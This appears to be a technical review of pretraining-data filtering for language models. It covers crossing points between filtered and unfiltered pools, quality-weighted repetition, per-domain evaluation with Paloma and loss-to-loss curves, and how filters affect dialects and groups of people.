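A 670-million-token sample is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between the pool and the RefinedWeb filter with pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each combination, they looked for the crossing point, the shortest run on the pool that beats the best result from the filtered text at any training length. These are the approximate crossing points for a model with a billion parameters, with the compute each one takes:

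| Pool | Passes over the pool | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 billion tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |

When the pool grows by a factor of 15, the compute needed for training on it to overtake training on the filtered text grows by a factor of about 150. With a small model, the pool may never overtake the filtered text. At 80 million parameters, it did so when it contained 670 million tokens, but not when it contained 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes over the pool to reach that point, so the model has to grow with the pool.

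To extend this to the full 240 trillion tokens, the researchers tried two rules for dividing compute between parameters and tokens: 600 training tokens per parameter, and four passes over the pool. Under each rule, compute at the crossing point followed a nearly straight line against pool size on logarithmic axes. Both lines reach 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

The crossing point is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs that Mohri and colleagues cite for frontier pretraining, and ten times a forecast they cite for the largest runs of 2030. It is also about 300,000 times the compute used to train Beam. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the usual formula.

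The two rules agree on the compute but imply very different runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOPs would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on about 42 passes through the pool. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both lines also rest on the same crossing points, some of which the researchers estimated by extending loss curves that hadn't crossed yet. Their agreement therefore supports the figure less than agreement between two separate sets of experiments would.

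There are other reasons to treat 10³⁰ as a rough guess:

- The largest pool in the experiments was 10 billion tokens, so the forecast extends the trend by a factor of 24,000. The experiments themselves cover a factor of 15.
- Small samples contain few duplicates and the full crawl contains many. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from a small pool and 83% when they used 20 times as many crawl files. One pass over the whole crawl would therefore already repeat many pages several times. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this to change their general conclusion, but it could move the crossing point.
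- All the models were dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token, unlike mixture-of-experts models such as Beam.
- The experiments stopped after pretraining, without the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.
- The text dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated writing.
- The forecast concerns RefinedWeb's rules only. A better filter might hold out for longer.

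The crossing point also depends on the training recipe. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay only between 0.1 and 0.5. The filtered text repeats far more often than the pool, so a better way to train on repeated data would probably help the filtered text more and move the crossing point further away.

I would not read the paper's claim that the best filter is no filter as advice for anyone training a model today.

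 Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

### Repeat rates that follow quality

A flat cut-off includes the best page as often as one that barely passed. Developers can instead include more copies of better pages. Fang and colleagues tried this with models of 7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. When they could choose from all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, a single copy of each top-ranked document worked best, with a CORE score of 46.1 against 44.4 for a random sample. When they had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, many of them duplicates, giving higher-ranked documents more copies, up to five each, scored 41.2, against 40.4 for a selection with as many different documents as possible. The advantage is small, but it appeared where text was scarce, as one would expect.

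In December 2025, *Olmo 3* made the idea a standard part of a pipeline. The team first removed duplicates aggressively, so that any repetition in the final corpus would be deliberate. For each of 24 topics, they then drew a curve that set the number of copies of a document according to its quality percentile. A flat cut-off would make this curve a single step. In one of their examples, the curve is zero for the worst 40% of the text and climbs to seven copies for the best 5%.

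The area under each curve must supply the tokens needed for its topic, which depend on the topic's share of the corpus and the length of the run. No document may appear more than seven times, a limit the developers found by experiment. A program then searches for a curve that meets these constraints.

Suppose a developer needs 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. A flat filter takes one copy of the top 25%. A sampling curve, which repeats higher-ranked text more often, might take three copies of the top 5% (150 billion tokens) and one copy of the next 10% (100 billion). *Olmo 3* reports that such curves produced better models than the flat filter when data was limited. This curve is stricter than the flat filter because it uses only 15% of the pool. In a longer training run, a few copies of the best text no longer fill the token budget, so the curve can include lower-ranked text.

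Reflection's engineers adopted the method for Beam and tested how far down the ranking to go. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, they divided their English web text into 20 tiers with equal numbers of tokens, kept the top few tiers and repeated them evenly to fill a fixed budget. Keeping the top three tiers worked best for the smallest models tested, and keeping the top six worked best for the largest. The real run was to be much larger than any of these, so the engineers extended the trend and kept nine tiers, or 45% of the text, without measuring whether nine was the best choice.

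They then kept the nine tiers fixed and compared ways of distributing repeats among them. The best schedule used about two copies of the top-tier text and progressively fewer of the lower tiers, for an average of about 1.5. Repeating all nine tiers equally would have needed about 10% more compute to reach the same loss. That difference measures the benefit of the schedule, not whether nine is the right number of tiers.

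Beam's filter is stricter than the 45% figure suggests, because the tiers contain only text that had already passed the rules for English pages. The top nine tiers hold 14% of deduplicated English tokens, which is close to the share of raw tokens that RefinedWeb's filter kept for Mohri and colleagues.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in how much of the pool a run covers. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens would cover a tenth of a pool the size of DCLM's. With that many tokens, a developer could train on the best tenth of the pool once or the best fortieth four times. Training on the raw pool instead of the best tenth would replace good pages with random ones without reducing repetition. Mohri and colleagues studied runs long enough to cover the whole pool several times, where the choice is between bad pages that are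 new to the model and good pages it has already seen dozens of times.

Repetition can't explain everything, though. In their tests, Beam's engineers shrank the available data along with the model, so that a small test run repeats its text about as often as the real run will. They call this data-limited subsampling. If they did the same when comparing tiers, keeping three tiers meant about 4.5 passes at every model size, and keeping six meant about 2.25, because nine tiers at 1.5 passes make 13.5 tiers' worth of text. By the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, repeating the text that much is equivalent to losing about 8% of the training tokens with three tiers and 2% with six, whatever the size of the model.

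So something else made six tiers better than three for the larger models. The tests also kept tokens per parameter constant, and Fang and colleagues found that this ratio most affects how well a model tolerates repeats. The most likely explanation is that larger models get more out of mediocre text. That agrees with the crossing points Mohri and colleagues found, which came after fewer passes for larger models.

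The DataRater experiments seem to suggest the opposite. Calian and colleagues found that the best share to discard from each dataset was the same for a very small model as for one with a billion parameters. But they probably had enough text to discard more without having to repeat any, at every model size they tried. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a billion-parameter model needs 20 billion tokens, and C4's 750 gigabytes contain well over 100 billion. Even a quarter of the 800-gigabyte Pile would be enough to train such a model without repetition.

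Their models may also have been too small to show the other effect, the growing value of mediocre text. Beam's engineers got little useful signal from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters, but found that the best share of text to keep grew as they tested larger models, up to about 6 billion. Calian and colleagues also compared only five discard settings, so they could have missed a moderate shift. Their finding makes it reasonable to tune a filter on a small model when text is plentiful. If the real run will have to repeat its data, the small test must do the same, or it will favour a filter that is too strict.

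## How out-of-distribution performance is measured

Most comparisons of strict and loose filters use a single average, such as the CORE score or the loss over three web corpora. An average can't show whether a filter made a model better at textbook prose and worse at forum threads. To find out, researchers need test text that differs from the filtered corpus in a known way.

Text that counts as out-of-distribution sometimes differs only slightly from the training data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) treats held-out DCLM text as in-distribution and C4 and the Pile as out-of-distribution. Compared with repeating the original data, adding synthetic text lowered the loss by 0.08 on DCLM, 0.12 on C4 and 0.15 on the Pile. This is good evidence for the method, but C4 is also filtered English text from Common Crawl, so it is much closer to DCLM than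 tweets in a dialect are.

### What to measure

The easiest test to run measures a model's loss on text from a named domain, such as one Reddit forum or one academic field. It needs no questions or answers, so researchers can run it on any text they can collect. But it measures only how well the model predicts the text, and a few common tokens account for much of the loss. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that 5% of a model's vocabulary accounted for about half of its total loss. Text length also affects the result. Short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexity, while long threads from the message board 4chan had low perplexity, probably because a long thread gives the model more context.

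Out-of-distribution performance can also be measured as accuracy on tasks unlike the reference set. For a filter that favours school material, these might be writing code or advising on a repair. But small models do little better than guessing on many tasks, so their scores are mostly noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, ranked 25 training corpora by how well models trained on them solved a set of mathematics problems. The ranking from models with 150 million parameters agreed with the ranking from billion-parameter models on 51% of pairs of corpora, about the rate expected by chance.

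Measuring instead how well the models predicted the text of the right answer, in bits per byte, raised agreement to 90%. This measure can also mislead, because it ignores wrong answers. A model's score can improve even if the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

Researchers can also fine-tune the models, training them further on a small set of examples from the target domain, before comparing them. Suppose a filter removes most threads about plumbing repairs, and the model trained on the filtered data predicts such threads worse than the other models do. If the gap disappears after fine-tuning on a thousand threads, the model probably lacked only the style, but if it remains, the model may lack knowledge about plumbing. The result also depends on the fine-tuning data and settings, and enough fine-tuning can hide a weakness that would affect people who use the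 model without fine-tuning it.

### How averages hide small domains

Suppose 96% of a test set is ordinary web pages and 4% is posts in a dialect. With invented numbers, a filter has these effects:

| Test text | Loss before filtering | Loss after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages (96%) | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Posts in a dialect (4%) | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Average over all tokens | 3.04 | 3.01 |

The average improves even though perplexity on the dialect posts rises by 65%. Weighting every domain equally would reveal the damage in this example, but with hundreds of domains, one bad result would again barely change the average loss.

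Averaging perplexities instead of losses has the opposite problem, because a single extreme domain can dominate the average. A model that Magnusson and colleagues trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers. If its perplexity on each of the other six domains from the same source were 20, the average over all seven would still be about 56,000. Reporting results for each domain separately avoids both problems.

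### Paloma

The benchmark that Magnusson and colleagues built, called Paloma, reports results in this way. It contains about 124 million tokens of English and code from 16 sources, which divide into 546 domains:

| Kind of source | Sources | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Common test corpora, such as C4, RefinedWeb and news articles | 7 | 18 |
| Finely divided collections: academic fields, Wikipedia topics, websites, Reddit forums, programming languages | 5 | 515 |
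| Tweets in African-American and White-aligned English | 1 | 2 |
| Fringe forums with much hate speech | 3 | 11 |

Paloma computes one perplexity per domain from the average loss over the tokens in that domain's documents. It evaluates each document separately and splits those too long for the model into non-overlapping pieces. Most domains have about 100,000 tokens each for validation and for testing, so small domains are measured as precisely as large ones. Perplexities are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary. For models that don't, researchers use bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens.

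A model trained on the test text will predict it too well. Paloma's rules therefore require researchers to remove every training document that contains a paragraph from the test data. The search for these paragraphs uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an exact match but occasionally reports a false match. It ignores paragraphs shorter than 13 tokens and those made only of punctuation, spaces and emoji. Code is exempt because its lines are short and often repeated. In six popular corpora, the rule removed between 0.002% and 2.8% of documents.

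Exact matching misses paraphrases and lightly edited copies. It also tends to remove long documents that people often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Removing them is acceptable in an experiment but would be a poor choice for a model that people will use.

Magnusson and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on each of the six corpora, for about 150 billion tokens. The C4 model's perplexity on arXiv papers is nearly eight times what uniform random guessing over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give, but its perplexity on another collection of academic papers is only 14. A likely cause is that C4 excludes pages with curly brackets, which are common in LaTeX, the typesetting code in the arXiv papers. The high arXiv perplexity therefore probably reflects unfamiliarity with LaTeX more than a lack of scientific knowledge.

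As training went from about 20 billion to 150 billion tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains, so a single early measurement could be misleading.

Paloma doesn't show which domains matter for which tasks. Across the six models, lower perplexity on C4 text went with higher accuracy on HellaSwag (a correlation of −0.77), while lower perplexity on RedPajama text went with lower accuracy (0.94). Six models are too few to make these figures precise, and the models' accuracy rankings changed a good deal between checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), but the figures are still a good reason not to rely on one validation set.

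### Loss-to-loss curves

A better model usually has a lower loss on most kinds of text. A filter can therefore lower the loss on forum threads by improving the model in general, even if the model is still worse at threads than its general ability would suggest. To separate the two effects, researchers use a loss-to-loss curve, which plots many models' loss on one kind of text against their loss on another. They then change something about the training and check whether the new models fall on the same curve.

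Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a shifted power law describes these curves well. For a model trained on corpus $p$, with loss $L_x$ on one kind of text and $L_y$ on another,

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_{x|p})^{\kappa} + E_{y|p}.$$

$E_{x|p}$ and $E_{y|p}$ are the lowest losses that training on $p$ could reach on each kind of text with unlimited data and unlimited model size. Researchers estimate them from how the losses fall with model size and training tokens, then fit $K$ and $\kappa$ to the points. If $\kappa$ is 1, the curve is a straight line. If $\kappa$ is larger, each further reduction in $L_x$ brings a smaller reduction in $L_y$, as happened when models trained on English web text predicted code.

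$E_{y|p}$ is especially useful for judging a filter. If the filter has removed nearly all code from $p$, the lowest loss on code that a model trained on $p$ can reach may be far above what a model trained on code could reach. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found substantial gaps of this kind even between corpora that looked similar.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used the curves to find which training choices matter. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints from published models and from their own models of up to 420 million parameters. They changed one factor at a time and fitted each new curve to between 200 and 800 checkpoints. They measured test loss as the models' loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks.

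Changing the pretraining data moved the curve most. The area between the old and new curves was 0.22, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for a change of tokenizer, architecture, model size, context length or optimiser settings. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a quite different design, hardly moved the curve. The changes other than pretraining data can make a model better or worse, but they mostly move it along the same curve.

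This comparison used FineWeb-Edu, C4 and the Pile, which differ far more than corpora produced by one filter at two settings. Deduplicating the Pile moved the curve only slightly. The study therefore shows that data can change how well a model generalises for a given validation loss, but changing a filter's threshold might have a much smaller effect. None of the models were fine-tuned on the test tasks.

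Two later papers agree that validation loss is a poor guide when the data changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses pretraining loss to compare architectures, but only when the data stays the same. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) changed the training data partway through a run, after which the same ordinary validation loss corresponded to a different level of benchmark performance.

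To avoid this, Sun and colleagues made new validation texts. They used a language model to extract the concepts behind benchmark questions, searched for web pages about those concepts, and rewrote the pages as varied explanations and problems. Loss on these texts tracked benchmark performance across the switch. The texts are "out of distribution" relative to the training data, but they cover the same subjects as the benchmarks, so loss on them can't show that a filter has made a model worse at understanding a dialect.

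### A filter that improves both losses

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains several models on an unfiltered pool and measures their loss on held-out pages from the pool ($L_x$) and on repair threads ($L_y$). The points lie on the line

$$L_y = 1.2\,(L_x - 2.0) + 2.3.$$

The developer then trains a model on filtered text with the same compute as the best of these models.

| Training text | $L_x$, pool pages | $L_y$, repair threads | $L_y$ predicted by the line |
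|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Filtered | 2.80 | 3.40 | 3.26 |

The filter improved both losses, but the loss on threads is 0.14 higher than the line predicts. An unfiltered model that trained long enough to reach a loss of 2.80 on pool pages would have about 13% lower perplexity on threads than the filtered model.

For a developer who can't train for longer, the filtered text is still the better choice, since it gives the better model on both measures. With more compute, the choice could change. Suppose further runs on filtered text follow the line $L_y = 1.0\,(L_x - 2.1) + 2.7$. The loss on threads then can't fall below 2.7, however long training continues. Training on the pool brings that loss below 2.7 once $L_x$ falls to about 2.33.

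### Common traps

Filtering the validation text can hide the harm done by filtering the training text. C4's held-out pages went through the same rules as its training pages, so they contain no curly brackets and no words from the obscenity list. Loss on them can't measure how a model is harmed by removing pages that contain either. In the example above, a validation set that resembled the filtered text would also lower $L_x$ by more than the model had really improved. The filtered model would then appear worse at threads than predicted, even if nothing was wrong.

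The same bias can make a result more convincing when the result goes against it. None of the three test sets that Mohri and colleagues used contains unfiltered web text, so the tests should have favoured the filtered datasets, but training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results.

Benchmarks that resemble the classifier's training examples cause a different problem, and exam questions, which some classifiers rank near the top of a corpus, are the obvious case. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report these losses for two Llama models of the same size, each trained on about 8 billion tokens:

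| Test | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five validation corpora | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| MMLU | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.26 | 5.63 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 3.96 | 3.76 |
| Average of the five benchmarks | 4.04 | 4.78 |

At equal validation loss, the FineWeb-Edu model's benchmark average is 0.74 higher than the C4 model's. MMLU alone accounts for more than four fifths of this gap, which shrinks to about 0.16 without it. The C4 model is ahead on both tests of common sense. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours school material, so the large gap on MMLU may reflect familiarity with exam questions more than broader ability.

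A comparison can also be unfair because one side used more compute. For example, the search for QuaDMix's settings took more GPU time than training the main model. If only one model will use the selected data, a fair comparison would train the baseline, which uses randomly selected text, for about 2.3 times as long.

Comparing corpora at equal compute is still unfair if the training settings suit only one of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version with stricter deduplication. DCLM gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. The fairest remedy is to tune the settings for each corpus.

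Wang and colleagues recommend a very small learning rate as an alternative that takes less compute. Across 23 ways of preparing data, it gave a ranking that closely matched the results of tuned billion-parameter models. However, it may be a poor way to compare strict filters, because a model that learns so slowly is unlikely to show the harm from repeating data many times.

Finally, a small difference may be noise. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, including several versions of DCLM with different quality filters. They repeated the billion-parameter runs with three random seeds, which change the initial parameters and the order of the data. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks. Accuracy also fluctuates within a run. Heineman and colleagues saw a range of 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge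 over the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model.

Suppose two filters differ by 1 point on a test where the standard deviation between seeds is also 1 point. With three seeds for each filter, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1/3 + 1/3}$, or about 0.8 points, so the result is weak evidence that one filter is better. Eight seeds for each filter would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. Averaging the last few checkpoints removes some of the noise with little extra compute, as Heineman and colleagues found, but it doesn't replace extra seeds.

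### A protocol for comparing two filters

1. Set aside test documents before running either filter. Remove every document from the pool that shares a paragraph with them, and remove near-copies as well.
2. Measure each filter's retention rate on the test domains, then choose three sets of domains before training any models:

   | Set | How to choose it | Example for an educational filter |
   |---|---|---|
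   | Favoured | Retention well above the filter's average | School tutorials, encyclopedia articles |
   | Disfavoured | Retention well below the filter's average | Repair threads, recipes, posts in a dialect |
   | Never seen | Sources outside the pool, which played no part in building the filter | Interview transcripts, letters from an archive |

Do this separately for each filter, since one may favour a domain that the other rejects.
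3. Give both filters the same total compute budget, including document scoring. Use the same model sizes, and make each test run repeat its data about as often as the real run will.
4. Tune the learning rate and weight decay for each corpus, using the same number of trial runs.
5. Train models of at least three sizes on each filtered corpus and on the unfiltered pool, with at least three seeds. Most of these 27 or more runs will have to be small. In DataDecide, models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs, and two similar filters are probably harder to rank than most pairs.
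6. Report the loss for every domain, with its standard error, and the average for each of the three sets. Include some tasks that don't resemble either filter's training examples. If people will fine-tune the model, repeat the comparison after fine-tuning.
7. Plot the loss on each set against the loss on held-out pages from the unfiltered pool, and check whether models trained on filtered data fall on the same curve as those trained on the pool.

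Choosing the evaluation sets in advance prevents a developer from selecting results that look good by chance. With 546 domains and a 5% significance level, about 27 domains would show a statistically significant difference by chance even if the filters were equally good.

If one filter does better on its favoured set and worse on its disfavoured set, the right choice of filter depends on what the model is for. A developer building a school tutor might accept the loss on repair threads, while one building a general assistant probably shouldn't. If the filter also does better on sources that weren't used to train it, the gain is less likely to come only from text that resembles its training examples.

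## What filtering does to performance outside the target distribution

Researchers test whether a filter helps or harms a model on text unlike what the filter selects by training models that differ only in the filter, then reporting results for each domain separately. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models this way in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. The models are small by current standards, at 1.5 billion parameters each, but the researchers changed one thing at a time and tested several filtering thresholds.

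### Question answering by domain

For one group of models, Longpre and colleagues scored C4's pages with the quality classifier that Google had used for its GLaM and PaLM models, which rates text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They removed the lowest-scoring pages at four thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the highest-scoring pages. They trained every model on about 185 billion tokens, roughly one pass over C4 or two over its most strictly filtered version.

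They then fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers, and tested it on question-answering datasets from several domains. The table gives the percentage change in score relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Questions | Worst 9% removed | Worst 16% removed | Worst 27% removed | Worst 54% removed | Best 27% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +1.2 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −5.0 |
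| Web pages | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −4.5 |
| Books | −2.2 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −6.7 | +2.1 |
| Biomedical | +6.1 | +3.7 | +1.8 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Academic | +6.4 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −2.7 |
| Common sense | +4.7 | +3.2 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Contrast sets (questions altered to make them harder) | +6.1 | +4.9 | +6.8 | +4.2 | −6.4 |
| Average | +2.5 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −3.1 |

Filtering helped most on biomedical and academic questions, even though the classifier gives research papers low scores. Performance barely changed on Wikipedia questions and fell at every threshold on book questions, although text from both sources resembles the filter's reference set. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a domain's quality scores don't predict how filtering will affect questions about it.

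The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the "academic" and "biomedical" groups contain few questions about research papers. They share three datasets of school science questions, and a filter that favours Wikipedia might well keep the text that helps with those. The result for books rests on a single dataset, NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but it is consistent, since all four ordinary filters lowered the score and the inverse filter raised it. Low-scoring web pages may include a lot of informal storytelling, but the study doesn't test this.

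The average gain was largest with the mildest filter, which removed only the worst 9%. This is consistent with the filter removing mostly junk at first and more useful text as it gets stricter. But each setting had only one training run, so a difference of 1 or 2% could be noise. The model trained on all of C4 appears twice in the paper's toxicity results, and its two scores on one test differ by 1.9 points.

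The researchers also removed whole sources from the Pile. Scores on academic questions fell by 5.9% when they removed the Common Crawl pages (27% of the data), but rose by 2.2% when they removed the academic papers (13%). The model evidently learned more about academic subjects from general web text than from the papers. Removing biomedical articles lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, so a specialised source can still improve performance on its own subject.

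An experiment on the age of pretraining data suggests that fine-tuning only partly repairs such gaps. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned them on five tasks whose examples had known dates. Each year between the pretraining data and the test data still lowered performance by about 0.4 points on average. Models with 20 million parameters showed almost no such effect, so researchers who test only very small models could miss it.

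### What toxicity filters do

Longpre and colleagues trained another group of models on C4 filtered for toxicity with Perspective, a Google classifier that rates text for insults, threats, profanity and similar content. They measured how often each model produced toxic text, and how well it identified toxic text after fine-tuning for that task. All figures are again changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

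| Pages removed | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic 5% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic 14% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic 24% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic 39% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic 8% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model worse at recognising toxicity, even after training on labelled examples. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on its hardest test set fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on a dataset of offensive social stereotypes fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. The inverse filter gave the best results at identifying toxicity, so it would suit a developer building a moderation tool.

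Perspective also scored the models' output, so the first column measures toxicity as the filter defines it. A model could produce fewer phrases that Perspective flags without becoming less hostile in other ways.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that question answering may have suffered because the models had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the quality filter that removed 54% of C4 slightly raised the average. The toxicity filter must have removed text more useful for these questions than the text the quality filter removed.

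Soldaini and colleagues got the opposite result while building Dolma. They removed toxic sentences instead of whole pages, and a strict threshold that removed about 30% of the text generally gave better benchmark results than a loose one that removed about 6%. They used the loose threshold because they needed the tokens. The choice of tests may explain part of the conflict. Dolma's benchmarks mostly cover common sense and school science. In the experiments on C4, toxicity filters had little effect on scores in those areas and mostly lowered scores on questions about Wikipedia and web pages.

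Removing toxic text from pretraining data may also make toxic behaviour harder to suppress later. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Li and others (not the DCLM team), which argues that pretraining on toxic text gives a model a better internal representation of toxicity, so developers can suppress toxic behaviour more easily after pretraining.

### Loss by domain

Loss can be measured on any text, including tweets, so it can reveal changes that question answering misses. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of web text, filtered with different heuristics. They plotted perplexity on separate parts of Paloma, including African-American English tweets, English from several countries, and posts from Gab and 4chan.

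C4's rule about final punctuation worked better on its own than either the full set of C4 rules or the Gopher rules, for both perplexity and benchmark tasks. Combining it with the Gopher rules worked best. These overall results don't establish that every dialect or forum benefited, but they do show that a filter can improve general prediction without a reference set of approved prose.

In another Dolma experiment, Soldaini and colleagues mixed sources in different proportions and measured perplexity on academic papers. A mix with 4.9% academic papers did almost as well as one with 24.2%, but a model trained only on web pages did worse on papers and also performed poorly on code. This suggests that cutting a domain to a fifth of its former share may do little harm, but removing nearly all of it can do a lot, as when C4's ban on curly brackets left a model performing poorly on LaTeX.

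Quality classifiers change both the mix of domains and the choice of pages within each domain. To separate these effects, *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format and recorded the mix that each of two quality classifiers produced. It then built corpora with those mixes but chose the pages within each domain at random.

The random selection reproduced part of the classifiers' benchmark gains, and a larger part for FineWeb-Edu's classifier than for the other. It kept perplexity on held-out text close to the baseline corpus's, while the quality filters raised it substantially. A developer can therefore get some of a quality filter's benefit without most of the harm to general prediction. The result also means that the harm comes largely from choosing certain kinds of page within a domain, so a developer who checks only the balance of topics will miss it. This is consistent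 with Nait Saada and colleagues, who found that a strict filter can raise loss even on its own reference set.

### Whose text the filters remove

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* used US high school newspapers to test whose writing GPT-3's quality filter scored highest. The newspapers share a genre and have writers of similar age, but the schools' circumstances vary widely. The study ran a copy of the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, then used a regression on 968 of the schools to separate the effects of wealth, education and location.

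A school's average score rose by about one percentage point for each of these changes, with the others held constant:

- Home values in the area doubled.
- The share of adults with a degree rose by 17 percentage points.
- The urban share of the county's population rose by 14 percentage points.
- The school had four times as many students.

These effects are modest, and together with the school's type and staffing they explain only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The filter was trained on news, books and Wikipedia, so it gives higher scores to text with the subjects and impersonal style common in those sources, and some groups of students write that way more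 often than others.

The same filter's scores did not reflect other kinds of quality. It scored articles from unreliable news outlets about as high as articles from reliable ones. Its scores for essays from an English-language exam depended far more on the exam question than on the examiner's mark. It scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied the people mentioned in texts rather than the people who write them. They ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents and 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and members of minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

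| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Filters for harmful text removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, while quality filters did the opposite. The quality filters change the balance more because they remove much more text, although the paper stresses the effect of the harm filters. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. According to the table's figures, that share falls to 21.2% with the list of banned words and rises to 24.7% with the filter based on Reddit links.

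Some of these removals may be desirable. Among Western women, the harm filters affected pornographic actors more often than people in any other occupation. The counts also leave out people without a Wikidata entry, including nearly everyone who writes forum posts.

The quality filters were poor at removing harmful text. The one based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a harm filter had flagged. This may help explain why quality filtering raised toxic output by 7–11% in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, but it can't be the full explanation, because their inverse filter raised toxic output by a similar amount.

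A filter can treat different national varieties of English similarly. Soldaini and colleagues ran their language filter on a collection of spoken and written English from nine countries, and it kept every document. Their toxicity classifier flagged similar shares of comments on Reddit forums for different countries, with differences of less than 5 percentage points. Neither check covers dialects within a country.

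*Data Caricatures* estimates African-American English's share of the documents in well-known corpora. The share was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering. It was 0.07% in C4 and 0.11% in a version of C4 that still contains the pages with banned words. It was about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth of FineWeb's share.

These figures come from the dialect model that human annotators often disagreed with. A stricter cut-off didn't help, since annotators found dialect features in only 23% of the C4 texts that the model rated above 0.9, about half the share among those it rated between 0.5 and 0.6. This also weakens the paper's comparison of 16 filters, which relied on web texts rated at least 0.8.

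Even correctly labelled texts may represent a group badly. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

### Removal and harm to users are separate claims

The studies of school newspapers, mentions of people and dialect filters show what filters favour or remove. They didn't train any language models, so they don't show whether a model serves a group worse when a filter removes the group's text. The model could still learn what it needs from the remaining text, and Dolma's experiment with academic papers makes that plausible for moderate cuts.

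In some cases, there is direct evidence that filtering harms prediction. In Penedo and colleagues' results, described earlier, models trained on FineWeb-Edu tended to have higher perplexity on African-American English tweets than models trained on FineWeb. Together with the thirtyfold difference in the share of such text, this supports both claims for one filter, although that filter also changed much else about the corpus.

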